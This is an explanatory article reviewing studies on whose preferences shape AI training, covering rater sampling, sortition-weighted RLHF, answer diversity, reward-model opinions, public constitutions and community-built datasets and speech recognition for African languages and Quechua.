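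Participants first filled in a survey about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment status, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence, but not their income. Education and employment status are the closest measures of socioeconomic status, but employment status only separates people with jobs from groups such as students and the retired, so a cleaner and a surgeon are in the same category.

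Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Kirk and colleagues say the sample still skews white, Western and educated despite the quotas.

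They also used the data to test how much the choice of raters matters. They drew groups of raters at random, picked the model each group scored highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that the population rated poorly. Groups of American men tended to choose models that suited the US population less well than those chosen by mixed groups. Groups of white Americans, however, chose models that suited the US population better on average than those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white Americans less well.

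The models' rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven places among those in Asia. But random groups of 100 people also disagreed widely about which of the top ten models was best, so some of these shifts are probably due to chance. Americans gave even the most popular model the top score only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

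### Choosing raters by lottery

In that test the raters chose among finished models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used the same data to train new ones. Its method, DemPO, borrows from citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to advise on policy. The volunteers rarely resemble the public, so the organisers choose among them by sortition, a lottery that allows only panels that meet demographic quotas.

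DemPO's quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment status, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the US adult population, so a group that makes up 20% of adults had to make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. As in raking, the quotas applied to each attribute separately and not to combinations such as older people without degrees. The largest panel that could meet every quota included 145 of the 1,394 raters.

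A small example shows why the panel shrinks so much. Suppose ten people volunteer, eight of them graduates, and the panel must be half graduates and half non-graduates. It can have at most four members, because only two non-graduates volunteered. A panel of four must include both of them, so their probability of selection is 1. The other two seats go to graduates, so each of the eight has a probability of 0.25.

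Many different panels can meet quotas on seven attributes, and there are many ways to run the lottery that picks one. Sana and colleagues used a procedure called LEXIMIN, which first makes the smallest selection probability as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This protects volunteers from having almost no chance of being selected. It also gives people with the same recorded attributes the same probability of selection.

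They then trained models in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and discards everyone else's ratings. Let *L<sub>i</sub>*(θ) be the average training error of a model with parameters θ on rater *i*'s comparisons. The error is large when the model favours the answer that the rater rejected. For a panel *S* with *k* members, training tries to minimise

$$\text{Hard}_S(\theta) = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{L_i(\theta)}{k}$$

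Because *L<sub>i</sub>* is an average, a rater who made 100 comparisons has no more influence than one who made 10. The Soft Panel method also gives this kind of equal voice, but it keeps all the raters and weights each one by their selection probability, π<sub>i</sub>:

$$\text{Soft}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i(\theta)}{\sum_i \pi_i} = \sum_i \frac{\pi_i L_i(\theta)}{k}$$

The probabilities add up to *k* because every panel has *k* seats. In the example, two probabilities of 1 and eight of 0.25 add up to 4. If the lottery ran many times, rater *i* would sit on a fraction π<sub>i</sub> of the panels and contribute *L<sub>i</sub>*/*k* to each of those, or π<sub>i</sub>*L<sub>i</sub>*/*k* on average. Adding this up over all the raters gives the Soft objective, so the Soft objective is the expected value of the Hard one:

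$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Hard}_S(\theta)\right] = \text{Soft}(\theta)$$

In the example, the two non-graduates get half the total weight, exactly as they would under ordinary reweighting.

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, starting from versions that had only been pretrained. For comparison, they trained models on the full pool without weights and on PRISM's census-matched US sample. As a statement of what Americans want from a chatbot, they used the "constitution" from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), which has 75 clauses on how an AI model should behave, drawn up with about 1,000 US adults. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

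At the largest size, the Soft Panel model beat the full-pool model in 52.0% of head-to-head comparisons, and the Hard Panel model beat it in 61.8%. The table gives each model's average score, meaning how many of the other four models it beat in a typical ranking.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Times each comparison was used, on average | Rivals beaten (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
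| None (pretraining only) | – | – | – | 1.49 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |

The order was the same for the two smaller models. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback moves a model towards the values of a representative public.

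### What explains the Hard Panel's lead

There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. The Hard Panel had American proportions of age, religion and so on, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, with 27 in Britain and the rest elsewhere. The sample that was actually American came second.

A bigger problem is that the Soft Panel gained only 0.08 points over the full pool, while the Hard Panel gained 0.53. If representativeness had raised the scores, the Soft Panel should have done about as well as the Hard Panel or better. The Soft objective represents the average of all the panels that the lottery could have drawn, so a model that minimises it fits that average at least as well as a model trained on any single panel. The Soft Panel model also learned from more people. By Kish's formula, its weights are worth at least 145 equally weighted raters, since no selection probability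 exceeds 1.

Repetition is one possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 training updates, enough for two passes through the full pool. The Hard Panel had far fewer comparisons, so its model was trained on each one about 20 times. The more often a model's data was repeated, the higher the model ranked. Models that have only been pretrained are poor at conversation, and more training on the same examples may have made some of them better assistants in general. A judge would probably prefer a better assistant regardless of the raters' values.

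Sana and colleagues did check a related explanation, that the models trained on the two small datasets had moved further from their starting point than the others. They retrained those models with fewer updates until the size of the change matched. The ranking stayed the same, and the Hard Panel's score barely fell, from 2.46 to 2.44. This is fairly good evidence that the size of the change doesn't explain the result. But it doesn't rule out repetition, because the shortened training still used each Hard Panel comparison about 12 times and each comparison from the US sample about 7 times.

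Luck is another possible explanation, because the team drew only one panel. The 145 people on it may have had unusually clear preferences, or preferences that happened to fit the constitution. The published margins of error don't account for this, since they come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings and not from drawing new panels. The results for the smaller models do little to rule out luck if they are based on the same panel, which seems likely.

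Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN's fairness may explain why the Hard Panel beat PRISM's US sample. But the Soft Panel takes its weights from the same lottery, so fairness can't explain why the Soft Panel fell behind. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would be to train models on several randomly chosen groups of 145 raters, with no quotas and the same number of updates. If those models did as well as the Hard Panel model, representativeness would explain little of its lead.

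The Soft Panel's small gain of two percentage points is also hard to interpret. The full-pool model gave more influence to raters who had made more comparisons, while the Soft Panel equalized the raters' total weights and then applied the demographic weights. Either the equalizing or the demographic weighting could account for the gain. However, the experiment may have understated what weighting can do, because the training program rescaled the weights within each batch of about 33 comparisons. A batch with mostly low-weight raters therefore influenced the model as much as any other.

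Demographic weights may also do little because raters' demographics poorly predict their judgements. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped people by how they had labelled tweets as sexist or not. In the English data, the groups showed no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The paper also cites earlier work in which such attributes explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings of sexism. If the same holds for chatbot answers, doubling the weight of raters without degrees would barely change the average preference.

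Researchers still disagree about this. One earlier study of toxic content found that grouping raters by a demographic attribute predicted their judgements no better than grouping them at random. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reached a different conclusion from the same data. Class may matter more in advice about debt or a dispute with a landlord than in judgements of toxic content, but neither study tested that.

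### When all the answers are alike

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. If a chatbot offers four versions of the same advice, a rater who wants something different has no way to say so, and giving that rater's choices more weight doesn't help.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how common this problem is. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample matched its population on age, gender, education and region, and the United States sample also matched on race. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked the best of four answers to each.

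The researchers had chosen answers that differed along two dimensions political scientists use to compare values around the world. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. When someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might offer comfort through faith and another might say that healing takes time.

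People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and in English nearly all the answers leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range of the models' answers. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

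This makes it hard to collect useful preference data. Developers usually generate several answers to a request by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included a traditional answer, and only 30% included a survival-oriented one. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values.

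A simple instruction worked much better. The researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, without saying which values, instead of having it generate each answer separately. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did so by default.

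To find out whether this affects training, the team reused PRISM's opening messages. They used a program based on GPT-4o as an artificial rater that always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition, and tried to teach that preference to two Llama models. With answers generated in the usual way, the trained models expressed the value hardly more than the originals did. Training on PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 different models, worked no better. With the deliberately varied answers, the trained models expressed the value more strongly than the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

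The artificial rater is an extreme case of reweighting, because it gives all the weight to people who consistently favour one value. If even that teaches a model almost nothing when the answers are alike, DemPO's milder weights are unlikely to teach it much. DemPO used the same PRISM answers, and their similarity may be another reason for the Soft Panel's small gain. That similarity also makes it less likely that the Hard Panel's lead came from its members' values, though the 75-clause constitution covers much more than these two dimensions.

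On a hand-labelled sample, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 86% of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% of the time on survival versus self-expression values. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and scored the trained models, so the results don't show that people would notice the difference. But every method used the same judge, so its errors are unlikely to explain why varied answers worked so much better.

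The team used this technique to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people rated the same answers, so researchers can see how much they disagree.

These raters are a different group from the 15,000 survey participants. The researchers hired them through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and level of education. Subsets of the raters, 2,215 people in all, are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education. Neither sample was balanced on income. The dataset is therefore better suited to studying differences in values than differences in class. Survival values may appeal more to people who worry about money, but a match between values and class would need evidence.

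### Whose opinions reward models favour

DemPO trained its models directly on raters' choices. Many developers instead start by training a reward model, which learns from preference data to predict how highly raters would score an answer. It can then score millions of new answers that no person sees. If the preference data over-represents better-off people, the reward model would probably favour their opinions.

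Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found roughly the opposite. Yang gave seven public reward models 493 questions from American opinion polls, along with the possible answers. Yang converted each model's scores for the answers into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the poll, then ranked 60 demographic groups by how closely their real responses matched these percentages. People with incomes under $30,000 were among the best-matched groups, as were people from the American South with less formal education.

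The reward models ranked the income groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.91 between their rankings, but the correlation for education was much weaker, at 0.42. Few studies of preference training measure income directly, and these results are evidence against the idea that such training always favours the better-off.

It's less clear why the reward models agreed well with the poorest group. The raters may have had low incomes, since Bassignana and colleagues expect crowd workers to lean towards the lower end. But some of these reward models were also trained on ratings by other AI models. The way agreement was measured may be responsible. When a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, those scores turn into nearly equal percentages. Any group whose members are spread evenly across the answers will then appear to agree with the model, whether the group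 is divided or some of its members answered carelessly.

One result from a comparison with PRISM participants supports this explanation. Pythia 7B, an older and fairly weak model, matched their overall opinions best, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The worst model, Beaver, scored 0.73. Pythia's high score would be less surprising if its opinions were vague than if it had captured public opinion better than stronger models. Yang collected most of the results in 2024, and current reward models may behave differently.

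Yang also tried to steer the reward models by telling them to answer as a member of a particular group. This had very little effect and often made the match with the group worse. Training on the group's own ratings may work better. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The study measured country, not class, but the method would work for any group with enough ratings.

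They started with a general reward model and checked how often it predicted which answer people in each country preferred. It was right 58.6% of the time on average, where guessing would score 50%. Further training on the country's ratings raised this to 62.1%. Oh and colleagues then tried to focus the training on what was distinctive about each country. They removed many of the comparisons on which the general model already agreed with the rater. They also gave less weight to those on which it disagreed strongly, since these might be mistakes or extreme views. The weight was

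$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{+} - r_{-})/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

where *r*<sub>+</sub> and *r*<sub>−</sub> are the general model's scores for the answers that the rater preferred and rejected, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a comparison gets a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the rejected answer one point higher, and 0.05 if it scores it three points higher. After some tuning, this method reached 63.4%.

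These gains are small, and some of them may be unrelated to nationality. Training a reward model on Chilean ratings also adapts it to PRISM's topics and short answers, and Canadian ratings might have done that just as well. The comparisons with other methods don't include a model trained on another country's ratings, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from nationality.

The weighting treats a group's strongest disagreements with the mainstream as the least trustworthy, but these may be the preferences that the mainstream has missed. The researchers tested the models separately on preferences they considered truly specific to a country. The tuned model predicted only 28.7% of these correctly, compared with 27.4% for ordinary training. Training only on disagreements, without the weights, raised this to 63.0% but cut overall accuracy to 46.9%, which is worse than guessing. A model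 trained that way learns to contradict the mainstream even when the country's raters agree with the mainstream.

### Asking people for rules

A developer can ask people directly how a model should behave instead of collecting thousands of ratings. Huang and colleagues did this in Collective Constitutional AI, the project that produced DemPO's 75-clause constitution. About 1,000 American adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and geography, proposed 1,127 rules through a website and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers used the votes to select rules, then grouped and rewrote them as a constitution. Anthropic used it to train a model through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns from written principles and needs far fewer human ratings.

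Huang and colleagues compared this model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic's staff wrote. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is better evidence of a change than DemPO offers, because the two models differed mainly in their constitutions. But the comparison was between the public and a company, so it doesn't show that a representative sample was necessary. A constitution written by 1,000 well-off volunteers might have reduced bias just as much.

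It is also unclear how closely such a model follows any particular rule. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. A rule about treating poor people with respect could win many votes and still have no noticeable effect on the model's answers.

Voting limits what a representative sample can achieve. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal reasoning, welcomes the public model's performance as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that the process is a form of majority rule. Low-income participants can be included in proportion to their share of the population and still lose every vote on which they disagree with everyone else.

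OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025 to review its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. According to the company, participants varied widely in age, gender, race and education, but they had to be able to read English. They ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 requests and explained their choices. OpenAI chose requests on which reasonable people might disagree and generated answers that reflected different opinions, which at least avoids asking people to choose among near-identical answers.

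OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. They differed most from the model over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is only a rough measure of support for the Model Spec, because its rules are open to interpretation and the model had learned from human preferences.

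Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to accept. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by the AI company LLMBase, lists the main outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a general or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. It also put off a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it reported changes to the Model Spec without measuring any resulting change in a model.

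The same participants had also written and rated criteria for a good answer to each request. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 requests, in *CoVal*. One request asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted evidence from real trials and a discussion of whether people would work less, and they didn't want the answer to imply that poorer people are lazy. Ratings of the answers alone would have shown which one participants preferred, but not why.

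For each request, the researchers also produced a list of up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. They tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. A little over 60% of the time, an individual preferred the answer that better met the criteria. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they describe the group's preferences better than those of its individual members.

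OpenAI used the criteria to score existing models, not to train new ones. If a developer trained a model on them, the short lists would transmit the majority's preferences most strongly, because they keep the criteria with the highest average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these lists often reflect the participants' dominant views. Recruiting more low-income people would change a list only if enough of them joined, or they felt strongly enough, to shift the average.

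## What do commissioned writing and community-run data projects add?

Reweighting can't supply text that nobody wrote, and raters can only choose among answers that a model has already produced. Overcoming both limits requires collecting new material, either by commissioning it or through a community-run project.

Most of the projects with published results concern language, especially African languages. The Week's *Africa's AI challenge* cites an estimate that even the best models score 10 to 30 percentage points lower on tests in these languages than in English. But hardly any of the projects recorded whether participants were rich or poor.

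### Who decides, who gets paid and who owns the data

The client sets the task, pays for the work and keeps the rights in a purely commissioned project, while the speakers make those decisions in a purely community-run one, whether or not anyone gets paid. Most projects fall between the two.

Karya, an Indian organisation, is closer to commissioned writing than to a community-run project. Its clients decide what they need, and Karya pays people on low incomes to record or translate it in their own languages, with royalties if the data is sold again. Karya is unusual in choosing contributors by income. Cohere's Aya project asked unpaid volunteers in many countries to write requests and good answers in their own languages, and Cohere released the results publicly.

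Masakhane, a network of people working on African languages, set the example for community-led work. *Natural Language Processing for African Languages* (Adelani, 2022) describes its method, participatory research. Speakers of a language, people who assemble datasets, programmers and testing specialists build the data together, and coordinators for individual languages supervise the work. Adelani and Masakhane used it to make datasets in 21 African languages for translating news and picking out names in text.

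Human labelling is expensive, so they aimed for only about 2,000 sentences per language for names and between 2,000 and 5,000 translated sentences for news. That was enough to be useful, because the most effective way to build a news translator was to train a large existing model further on a small amount of good translation. Adelani also found that the word representations other researchers had built for Twi and Yoruba from web text were poor because the text was scarce or bad, and that carefully chosen text produced better ones.

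WAXAL, a collection of African speech named after the Wolof word for "speak", is harder to classify. Google provided the money and technical support, according to TechCabal's *Google joins push to localise AI for African languages with speech database*. But five African organisations, including Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana, led the collecting between 2021 and 2024. In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) call the project a community-owned partnership because the five partners keep full ownership of the data.

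However, the partners' ownership gives them little control. WAXAL carries a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone, including Google and its competitors, use the data commercially if they credit the source. The partners can build on the data without asking Google, but they can't stop others from using it. The owners are universities and companies, and the people who made the recordings own none of the data.

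### Text that was already online

It makes sense to look for existing text before asking people to write more. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria lab that is building models for 40 African languages. Only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, the archive behind most pretraining corpora, are in an African language. The lab recruited 85 contributors in 19 countries, who listed 700 web addresses in 34 languages as starting points for Common Crawl's next search of the web. Crawlers follow links, so one good address can lead to many others.

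The late-2025 crawl then collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, and the number of African-language pages rose by 343,000. Pages in Setswana increased by 279% and pages in Luganda by 160%. The lab credits its campaign with this growth. But Common Crawl's coverage changes between crawls, and the lab doesn't compare these websites with similar ones that nobody suggested, so some of the increase might have happened without the campaign.

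If the 28.75 million pages included the 343,000 extra pages, the extra pages made up only 1.2% of the total. Many African websites publish in English, French or Arabic, so finding an African website is easier than finding text in an African language.

The lab also got a smaller number in its own checks. It started with a shortlist of 892,000 pages from the enlarged crawl and kept only those on which two language-detection programs, AfroLID and GlotLID, agreed. That left 109,062 pages, less than a third of the reported increase. The true number of African-language pages is probably higher than this count, since AfroLID is unreliable on web text and a page fails whenever either program gets it wrong.

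The lab also argues that much of the African text thought to be missing from the archive was already there, labelled as the wrong language. If a program labels a Hausa page as Arabic, nobody looking for Hausa will find it. The evidence comes from *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026). More than 80 annotators marked which parts of web pages were in languages they knew, producing 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages and varieties. The researchers then tested eight language-detection programs on these lines.

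The F1 score combines how often a program is right when it names a language with the share of that language's lines it finds, and a perfect score is 100. GlotLID scored 96.5 on a set of clean, professionally translated sentences but only 68.6 on the CommonLID web pages, counting only the languages it covers. AfroLID scored 43.5. CLD2 had the best score, 79.3, but it covers only 68 of the 109 languages.

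Language identification programs learn many languages mainly from the Bible and other religious texts, because little else is available. GlotLID, one such program, tends to pick out religious writing when it sorts web pages. Programs trained this way probably miss informal writing most often, which would disadvantage people who write online only in chats and comments.

These results show that the labels are unreliable, but they don't measure how much African text is mislabelled. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing programs and datasets to choose pages for the annotators, so text in a language that no program recognised was unlikely to reach them. Some volunteers ran out of pages to label.

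The lab also reports that general-purpose AI models score about 24 points lower than specialised language detectors. It attributes this result to CommonLID, but the result comes from several test sets combined. On African languages, GlotLID scored 90.6 and the best general model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 66.6. The gap is a good reason to use a specialised detector, but it doesn't show how much text remains to be found in the archive.

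Even with perfect labels, a crawl can only recover what people have already put online. The lab's crawl, combined with the best existing collections, contains 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili account for about half of the tokens, while 173 of the languages have fewer than a million each. People may speak those languages every day without writing anything online that a crawler could collect.

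### Why so many projects record speech

About 465,000 people speak Puno Quechua in the Puno region of Peru, where schools teach almost entirely in Spanish. As a result, most speakers can't read or write their own language, according to *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues, 2026). They can't type a request to a chatbot in Quechua, and a corpus of Quechua writing would leave most of them out. A program that turns their speech into text would help with both problems.

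Speech collections can still exclude people who can't read. Many ask volunteers to read sentences aloud, because the text then serves as the transcript. WAXAL's organisers instead showed people pictures on at least 50 topics and asked them to describe what they saw in their own language, which someone who has never been to school can do.

But someone then has to transcribe the recordings, because programs learn to recognise speech mainly from recordings with transcripts. WAXAL holds about 14,100 hours of such descriptions, and paid local experts have transcribed about 2,340 of them. Huaman and colleagues have checked transcripts for only 14.7% of the spontaneous speech in their dataset, which they attribute to low literacy in Quechua. A shortage of people who can write the language therefore still limits what a model can learn from people who only speak it.

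Many volunteers are also missing from the transcribed recordings, which developers will find easiest to use. More than 7,000 people made recordings at the University of Ghana alone, according to iAfrica, but WAXAL's transcribed recordings come from only 5,021 speakers across all 19 languages. That leaves out at least about 2,000 of the Ghanaian volunteers. The transcribed part is still growing. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) put it at about 1,250 hours when Google launched the collection in February.

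### When volunteers were asked to write

Tamazight, also called Berber, has more than 40 million speakers, mostly in North Africa. In January 2024, three non-profit organisations in Catalonia launched Awal, a website where speakers could translate sentences into Tamazight and check one another's work. The paper *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) covers the site's first 18 months.

The organisers tried to make contributing easy. The site could supply a sentence to translate and a machine translation to correct. It accepted two alphabets and any dialect, awarded points for every character typed and ranked users on a leaderboard. By June 2025, 286 people had registered, but only 66 had contributed anything. They had recorded 3 hours of speech and produced 6,421 translations, of which 2,182 had passed the site's checks.

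A single weekend event in Barcelona in February 2024 produced more than 3,500 translations and an hour of speech. The totals appear to include these, which would mean the rest of the 18 months added fewer than 3,000 translations. People evidently contribute when someone brings them together, but few continued on their own.

Öktem and Boudichat interviewed promoters and contributors to find out why. Many fluent speakers didn't trust their own writing. Most had never had the chance to learn Tifinagh, the official script. Some regularly wrote to their families in Tamazight using Latin letters but thought this wasn't good enough for a public record. Most of the data came from academics, linguists and activists.

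The organisers' location mattered too. Their publicity was mainly in Catalan, which few people in Morocco read. Only 12% of the translations were to or from French or a form of Arabic, the other languages that speakers in Morocco are most likely to know. The interviews also suggested that elderly women in the diaspora spoke purer forms of the dialects than younger people did, but a website that rewards typing is unlikely to attract these women.

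Awal collected speech through Common Voice, a Mozilla Foundation platform where volunteers read sentences aloud from a screen, so people who couldn't read Tamazight couldn't contribute by voice either.

The amount of text Awal collected looks less inadequate by Masakhane's standards. Adelani's translation datasets had 2,000 to 5,000 sentences per language, and Awal collected more than that in total, but its volunteers split their work among six other languages and two alphabets. The largest combination, Catalan with Tamazight in Latin letters, had 1,718 translations. A narrower project might have collected enough to improve an existing translation model in at least one direction.

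Öktem and Boudichat now recommend concentrating on academics and activists, while helping other speakers gain confidence in writing. This would probably produce more data, so it may be the right choice for a language with almost none. But the most educated speakers would write most of the new data, so it would have the same kind of skew as the old.

Huaman and colleagues had more success in Puno, where they ran a campaign with a local university and a community group in January and February 2026. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 (38%) contributed, compared with 23% for Awal. Only 31 completed the whole campaign. The released collection, which includes recordings from earlier rounds, has about 35 hours each of people reading sentences and speaking freely.

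Several differences could explain the better result. Volunteers in Puno could answer questions in their own words, on subjects such as farming and health care. They received certificates and vouchers, and the campaign took place where most speakers of the language live. The two projects differed in all these ways, so it's impossible to say which mattered most.

### Who the contributors were

| Project | Known contributors | Reward | Background details reported |
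|---|---|---|---|
| WAXAL (transcribed speech) | 5,021 speakers | Pay for transcribers | Age, gender, language, place of recording |
| CommonLID | More than 80 annotators, mostly language-technology researchers | Co-authorship | Professional affiliation |
| Awal | 66 translators, mostly academics, linguists and activists | Points and a leaderboard | Dialect, if the user gave it |
| Puno Quechua | 151 volunteers | Certificates and vouchers | None |

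None of these projects reports its contributors' income or schooling, or whether they lived in the countryside. WAXAL's "place of recording" only distinguishes settings such as indoors, outdoors and an office. A university that recruits volunteers may well attract its own students, and the details collected for WAXAL can't rule that out. A collection can therefore include thousands of African voices and still over-represent the best-educated people in each country.

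This matters less for some tasks. A researcher can recognise a page of Hausa as well as a farmer can, so CommonLID probably loses little by relying on experts. They also seem to have worked carefully, since when two or more people labelled the same line, they truly disagreed only about 2.3% of the time. But a researcher and a farmer may speak Hausa differently, and they would certainly ask a chatbot about different things.

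The gap would be easy to fix, because volunteers who already give their age and gender could answer one more question. The organisers could then see who was missing while still collecting data, and recruit those people.

### Error rates before and after

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the program's transcript with a correct one and count the mistakes:

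$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100%, because a program can add any number of words that nobody said.

Diack and colleagues tested three models on WAXAL's 19 languages before and after training them on its transcribed recordings. None of the voices in the test appeared in the training data, so the models couldn't do well just by fitting to particular speakers.

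| Model | Word error rate before (%) | Word error rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large-v3 (OpenAI) | 122.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 3n 2B (Google) | 98.1 | 43.4 |
| MMS-1B (Meta) | 51.2 | 42.3 |

The first two models were useless in these languages before the extra training. MMS already supported 17 of them, so it had less room to improve. Its error rate after training also covers Dagbani and Ikposo, which the original model couldn't handle at all, so the comparison slightly understates its improvement. For the 17 languages it already supported, the error rate fell to about 40%.

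Gemma still gets four words in ten wrong, but the word error rate exaggerates the problem because many African languages build long words out of several parts, and one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Measured by letters, Gemma's error rate fell from 47.8% to 16.8%. Diack and colleagues also had another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate how much of the meaning survived in Gemma's transcripts. The average was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in a check of 99 examples, Gemini's scores agreed fairly well with those of native speakers. The failures can still be serious, as in one Akan example where a description of women standing became one of women at a shop.

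The same recordings can also help one model but not another. After training, Whisper got stuck repeating itself on most of the Malagasy recordings and had an error rate of 106%, compared with 23% for Gemma. Whisper also did badly in Amharic, partly because of how it breaks up Amharic letters. More recordings probably wouldn't have fixed either problem.

The models also improved on recordings from other projects, but the results were weaker. On four languages from Common Voice, Whisper's error rate fell from 128% to 68% and Gemma's from 154% to 79%. Both still get most of the words wrong, so neither is ready for use in a clinic or a bank.

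Huaman and colleagues report far lower error rates for Puno Quechua. They first trained a fairly small model on 65 hours of Quechua speech without transcripts, then on 36 hours with checked transcripts and 30 hours transcribed by omniASR, a much larger public model. The smaller model's error rate was 2.1% for sentences read aloud and 3.2% for spontaneous speech.

Those figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. WAXAL's researchers kept the test speakers out of the training data, but Huaman and colleagues don't report doing so. The model's error rate rose to 27.4% on 16 minutes of speech from radio and social media, while OmniASR's was 23.7% on the same recordings without any extra training. The model trained on the volunteers' data is very good with recordings like theirs but only moderately good with other speech.

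Still, the automatic transcripts cut the error rate for spontaneous speech from 13.6% to 3.2%, so automatic transcription can partly make up for the shortage of people who write Quechua. The smaller model also needs about 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 30 for omniASR. A local organisation could run it on an ordinary computer, which may matter more in Puno than a few points of accuracy.

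### How much speech is enough?

Every hour of transcribed speech costs money, so organisers need to know when to stop collecting in one language and start on another. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language access, compiled experiments in which several groups trained speech recognisers on different amounts of data.

| Language | Model | Hours of training speech | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
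| Kinyarwanda | Whisper | 100 | 10.9 |
| Kinyarwanda | Whisper | 200 | 9.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | Wav2Vec-BERT | 250 | 10.9 |
| Kinyarwanda | Wav2Vec-BERT | 500 | 9.6 |
| Swahili | Wav2Vec-BERT | 200 | 9.7 |
| Swahili | Wav2Vec-BERT | 400 | 8.8 |
| Zulu | Wav2Vec-BERT | 250 | 16.3 |
| Kikuyu | Wav2Vec-BERT | About 140 | 25.2 |
| Fulani | MMS | 120 | 40 |

From all its results, CLEAR Global estimated that doubling the amount of speech cuts the error rate by 19.2%. If *E*(*n*) is the error rate after training on *n* hours, then

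$$E(2n) = 0.808 \times E(n)$$

At that rate, halving the errors takes a little over three doublings, or about 9.5 times as much speech. CLEAR Global stresses that the estimate is only an illustration because it combines a few very different languages and models.

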